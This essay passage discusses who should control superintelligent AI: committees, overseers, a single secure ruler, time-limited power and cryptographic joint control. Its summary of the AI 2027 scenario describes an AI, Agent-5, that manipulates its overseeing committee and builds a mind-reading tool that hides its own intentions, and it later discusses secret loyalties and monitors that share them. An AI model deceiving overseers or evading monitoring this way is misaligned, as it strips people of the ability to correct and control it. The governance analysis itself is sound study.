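*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, contains the most detailed picture of such a committee. In the scenario, a leading American company called OpenBrain has an AI, Agent-4, that may be working against the company. A committee must decide whether to slow down, and the story has a different ending for each choice.

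In one ending, the company keeps racing to build more capable AI. Its next system, Agent-5, uses internal messages to predict what would worry or reassure the committee, and arranges the evidence accordingly. It even builds a tool for reading AIs' thoughts that is accurate whenever anyone tests it but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. The committee is delighted and gives Agent-5 more freedom, and by 2030 almost everyone is dead. Having several members on a committee is no protection if they all depend on the same adviser and it is deceiving them.

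In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. The company discovers what Agent-4 has been doing and replaces it with AI whose reasoning people can read. The president then merges five competing American projects into OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. In return, the leaders of those projects join OpenBrain. The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president.

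The members of a small group that controls superintelligent AI all sought power, and some imagine taking over the world, though none of them would put it that way. An executive tells himself that he must act first because the president will soon order the AI to obey the president personally. The president, in turn, justifies his own plan on the grounds that nobody voted for the executive. Each sees his plan as a defence against someone else's, a temptation that a ruler without rivals would not have.

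Nobody acts on these thoughts, partly because some members have scruples. Others fear betrayal, either by allies who lose their nerve or by the AI. They also don't want to deceive the safety researchers who are trying to save their lives. A secret loyalty would also be harder to hide now that people can read the AI's reasoning. The members then agree on rules, including changes to the Spec, the document that describes how the AI should behave.

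| Rule | What it makes harder | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| The full committee must approve changes to the Spec | One member changing whom the AI obeys | All the members changing it together |
| The committee's orders outrank those of any one leader | A leader using the AI against a decision of the committee | Abuse on matters the committee has not decided |
| The AI must not help with unapproved attempts to change later systems' goals | Secret loyalties | Any change the committee approves |
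| All members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the AI's logs | Plotting with the AI's help | Plotting without it, or abuse that every member supports |

These rules protect the members from one another, but they give everyone else much less protection from the committee. They also don't bind the president on the largest decision in the story. In February 2028 he consults the committee but decides alone to race China for outright victory.

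*AI 202X*, another scenario, quotes a later passage in which the committee asks its AI whether the Spec should serve all humans or only Americans, whether each committee member's view should count equally, and whether there should be safeguards against the committee's own hunger for power. The rest of the world might want to help answer these questions.

The scenario is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how often such a committee would hold together. In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), its creators call the extreme consolidation of power in the committee "less-than-desirable". Their later plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, has the United States and China agree to delay superintelligent AI until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox say the plan would spread the technology's power widely and keep the whole process reversible. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), a slower pace could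 reduce several problems, including concentrated power.

### Who oversees the overseers

People who worry about an AI company's leaders often propose that another body oversee them. *Moral hazards in AGI development*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found, warns that overseers who could direct the AI would also be tempted to use it to make themselves emperors, and that they may be even less trustworthy than the programmers.

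Arbital's remedy is to require both the programmers and the overseers to agree to a task before the AI carries it out. The two groups must also need each other in practice, regardless of the rules. If the overseers could rebuild the AI in a month to obey only them, the programmers could block a task for only that long.

As with the five laboratories, requiring agreement makes a large difference. If each body has an independent 20% chance of wanting to abuse the AI, the risk is 4% when both must agree and 36% when either can act alone, compared with 20% for a single body with no overseer. A second body therefore adds to the risk if it has its own copy of the AI, and provides no protection if it can only give advice.

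Requiring real consent from two bodies works best when one can't share in what the other takes. Control of superintelligent AI is easy to share and worth more than any treasury, so both bodies could gain by seizing it together.

### The case for one secure ruler

The discussion so far has treated one person with absolute power as the outcome to avoid. But there is a serious argument that such a person might behave well, and that we should instead fear the struggle to share or win power.

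Rulers have done terrible things partly because most could lose power at any time, and losing it could mean death for them and their families. They also wanted wealth that they could get only by taking it from others. King Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congolese for rubber, and Russian landowners in financial trouble demanded more from their serfs. Many rulers were also badly informed. In 1959 a Soviet party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple his region's meat production, and slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years.

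A ruler with superintelligent AI and no rivals would have none of these reasons to do harm. She could make everyone rich with one instruction and hardly notice the cost, so she would need only a little goodwill towards strangers to do it, and most people have at least that much. If the AI also extended her life, she would have centuries to reflect, with an adviser who knew almost everything and critics she had no need to fear. On this view, people are corrupted by competing for power, and most would become better once their power was secure.

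Giving many people superintelligent AI would bring the competition back. Suppose 100 people each have AI that can invent new weapons, and each has a 1% chance of using it to attack everyone else. The chance that at least one of them attacks is 63%. Better AI would also help people defend themselves, by curing an engineered virus or shooting down a drone, but the defence would have to work against every kind of weapon. Someone who accepts this argument might put the risk of a truly horrible ruler at 1% to 10% and still prefer one ruler to 100 rivals.

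That comparison doesn't count against a committee that controls one AI together. Its members have no separate systems to fight with, and seven people are less likely than one to settle on horrible values. If secure power is good for people, a secure committee should be better than a secure individual. But a committee is hard to keep secure, because each member has six colleagues who might remove her, and according to this argument, fear of removal is what corrupts people.

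The argument also makes the doubtful assumption that cruel people are rare among those who might end up in control, not just in the population. To use invented numbers, suppose 4% of people are cruel for the sake of it, and that being cruel multiplies a person's odds of ending up in charge of an AI project by five. About 17% of the people in charge would then be cruel. With a selection effect that strong, choosing the ruler by lottery might matter more than anything that happens to her afterwards.

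A ruler doesn't have to be cruel to do great harm. Leopold treated Belgians far better than he treated the Congolese, who had much less power to resist him. He wanted rubber, whereas a ruler with superintelligent AI would need nothing from her subjects, but that wouldn't necessarily protect them. Americans did great harm to Native Americans despite having little need of their labour. A ruler might prefer creatures she had designed to her human subjects, or force everyone to adopt her religion because she sincerely believed it was for their own good.

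In the Swiss experiments, leaders who had no rivals and faced no punishment behaved worse as their power grew. But they could still gain money, which a ruler who already owned everything might not care about. She might care a great deal about admiration, since many people who are rich and physically safe still worry about what others think of them, and she could use superintelligent AI to make everyone admire her.

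A ruler with centuries to think might still not think well. People often change their values because something has gone wrong in their lives, and someone who could have any pleasure on request might never feel the need to. She might also prevent herself from reflecting, for example by ordering the AI never to question her faith. Suppose that each year she has a 2% chance of beginning serious moral reflection and a 1% chance of ruling it out forever. Even with unlimited time, the chance that she would begin reflecting is 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or about 67%, because she might rule it out first.

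The other danger is flattery. Rulers have often preferred advisers who agree with them, and a ruler could easily ask a superintelligent AI to be gentler with her. But she might have to ask, and she would know that she had. Frightened advisers told past rulers what they thought the rulers wanted to hear, while the AI would know the truth and could tell it. The AI could also lead her towards almost any ideology without lying, by choosing which ideas to raise and when. Her eventual values might then depend more on the people who trained the AI than on her.

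A committee offers some protection because its members can notice when one of them has lost touch with reality. This protection fails if they all take advice from the same flatterer.

### Holding power only for a while

Another objection to committees is that they design things badly. Members trade concessions until the plan makes no sense, and they may be too slow in an emergency. If somebody is about to release an AI that would kill everyone, the people who happen to control the best system may have to prevent the release, because no competent worldwide body exists to do so.

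A small group that controls superintelligent AI should not necessarily decide what happens next. If the Romans had been able to make their morals permanent, we would still have slavery, and our descendants may find some of our views just as bad. The group's task could be limited to preventing a catastrophe and then handing the larger questions to a process that lets people's values keep developing. A committee should find this easier than designing a whole future, since its members would have to agree on much less.

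If a small group controlled superintelligent AI only for the length of an emergency, its members would also judge when the emergency had ended. Switzerland's Federal Council kept some of its wartime powers until voters took them back in 1949. A group with superintelligent AI could block such a vote. To prevent this, it would need to set a date for the handover in advance and give up the ability to cancel it.

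Arbital considers limiting the temptation more radically by eventually building AI that takes orders from no one. It would follow something like "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. That would stop anyone from misusing the AI, but also from correcting it if its builders had made a mistake. Arbital advises against building the first superintelligent AI this way, so somebody would still have to hold the power in the meantime.

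### Making joint control real

A rule that five of seven members must approve every major command gives little protection if one member can issue the command alone. Engineers could enforce the rule by splitting a cryptographic key into seven parts, so that authorising a command takes at least five members. But if three members refuse, die or lose their parts, the other four can't authorise anything. Orders to stop the AI should therefore need fewer approvals than orders to act.

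The key protects only the commands. A member doesn't need his colleagues' approval if he can copy the AI's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to other computers, retrain it, or have his guards control the building where it runs. The committee must jointly control the weights, the training and the machines, or one member may be able to act as Arbital warned that the overseers might. Cryptography also can't stop a member who appoints four of his colleagues from controlling five votes.

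Shared logs, as in *AI 2027*, would make it harder for a member to plot with the AI's help, but the committee may not be able to read them all. In the scenario, 400,000 copies of one system think at 75 times human speed, so in a day they do as much thinking as one person could do in about 82,000 years without a break. The members would have to rely on other AI to find the suspicious parts, and if it came from the same developer, it might share any secret loyalty the first system had. The logs would reveal abuse by the whole committee only if an outside body, such as a court, could also read them.

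AI that refuses to help anyone seize power could provide the check that soldiers and officials used to provide by refusing. In its report on coups, Forethought recommends that developers write this refusal into the documents that govern AI behaviour, and that AI refuse to build secret loyalties into the later systems it works on. Clear cases are fairly easy to specify. But in a constitutional crisis, courts and leaders may disagree about what is legal, and a plotter could have another AI prepare an excellent argument that his coup is lawful.

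A plotter could also retrain the AI until it stopped refusing. Designing it to resist retraining would be dangerous, because its developers might need to correct faults in its values. One compromise is to build AI that may refuse to act but never resists a shutdown, and to require the whole committee's approval for retraining. A plotter who controlled the off switch could then disable the AI but not use it. Disabling it could still leave a country defenceless if its army depended on that AI.

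Auditors can look for secret loyalties, but Forethought warns that they may have weaker AI than the company they are checking and little access to the training data. An army that tests robots before buying them may be years too late if the loyalty began inside the company, so the checks have to start before AI takes over the research. Forethought also advises governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to ensure that no single person can command enough of it for a coup. Using several suppliers helps little, however, if they all built their systems with the same company's AI.

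Someone who has already won sole control has no reason to accept any of these arrangements. Forethought argues that even powerful people should want them while they don't know who will win. An executive with a one in ten chance of gaining sole control will probably not gain it, and may have to live under a rival instead. He has less reason to share control as he pulls ahead, so he is most likely to agree to it while the race is still close.
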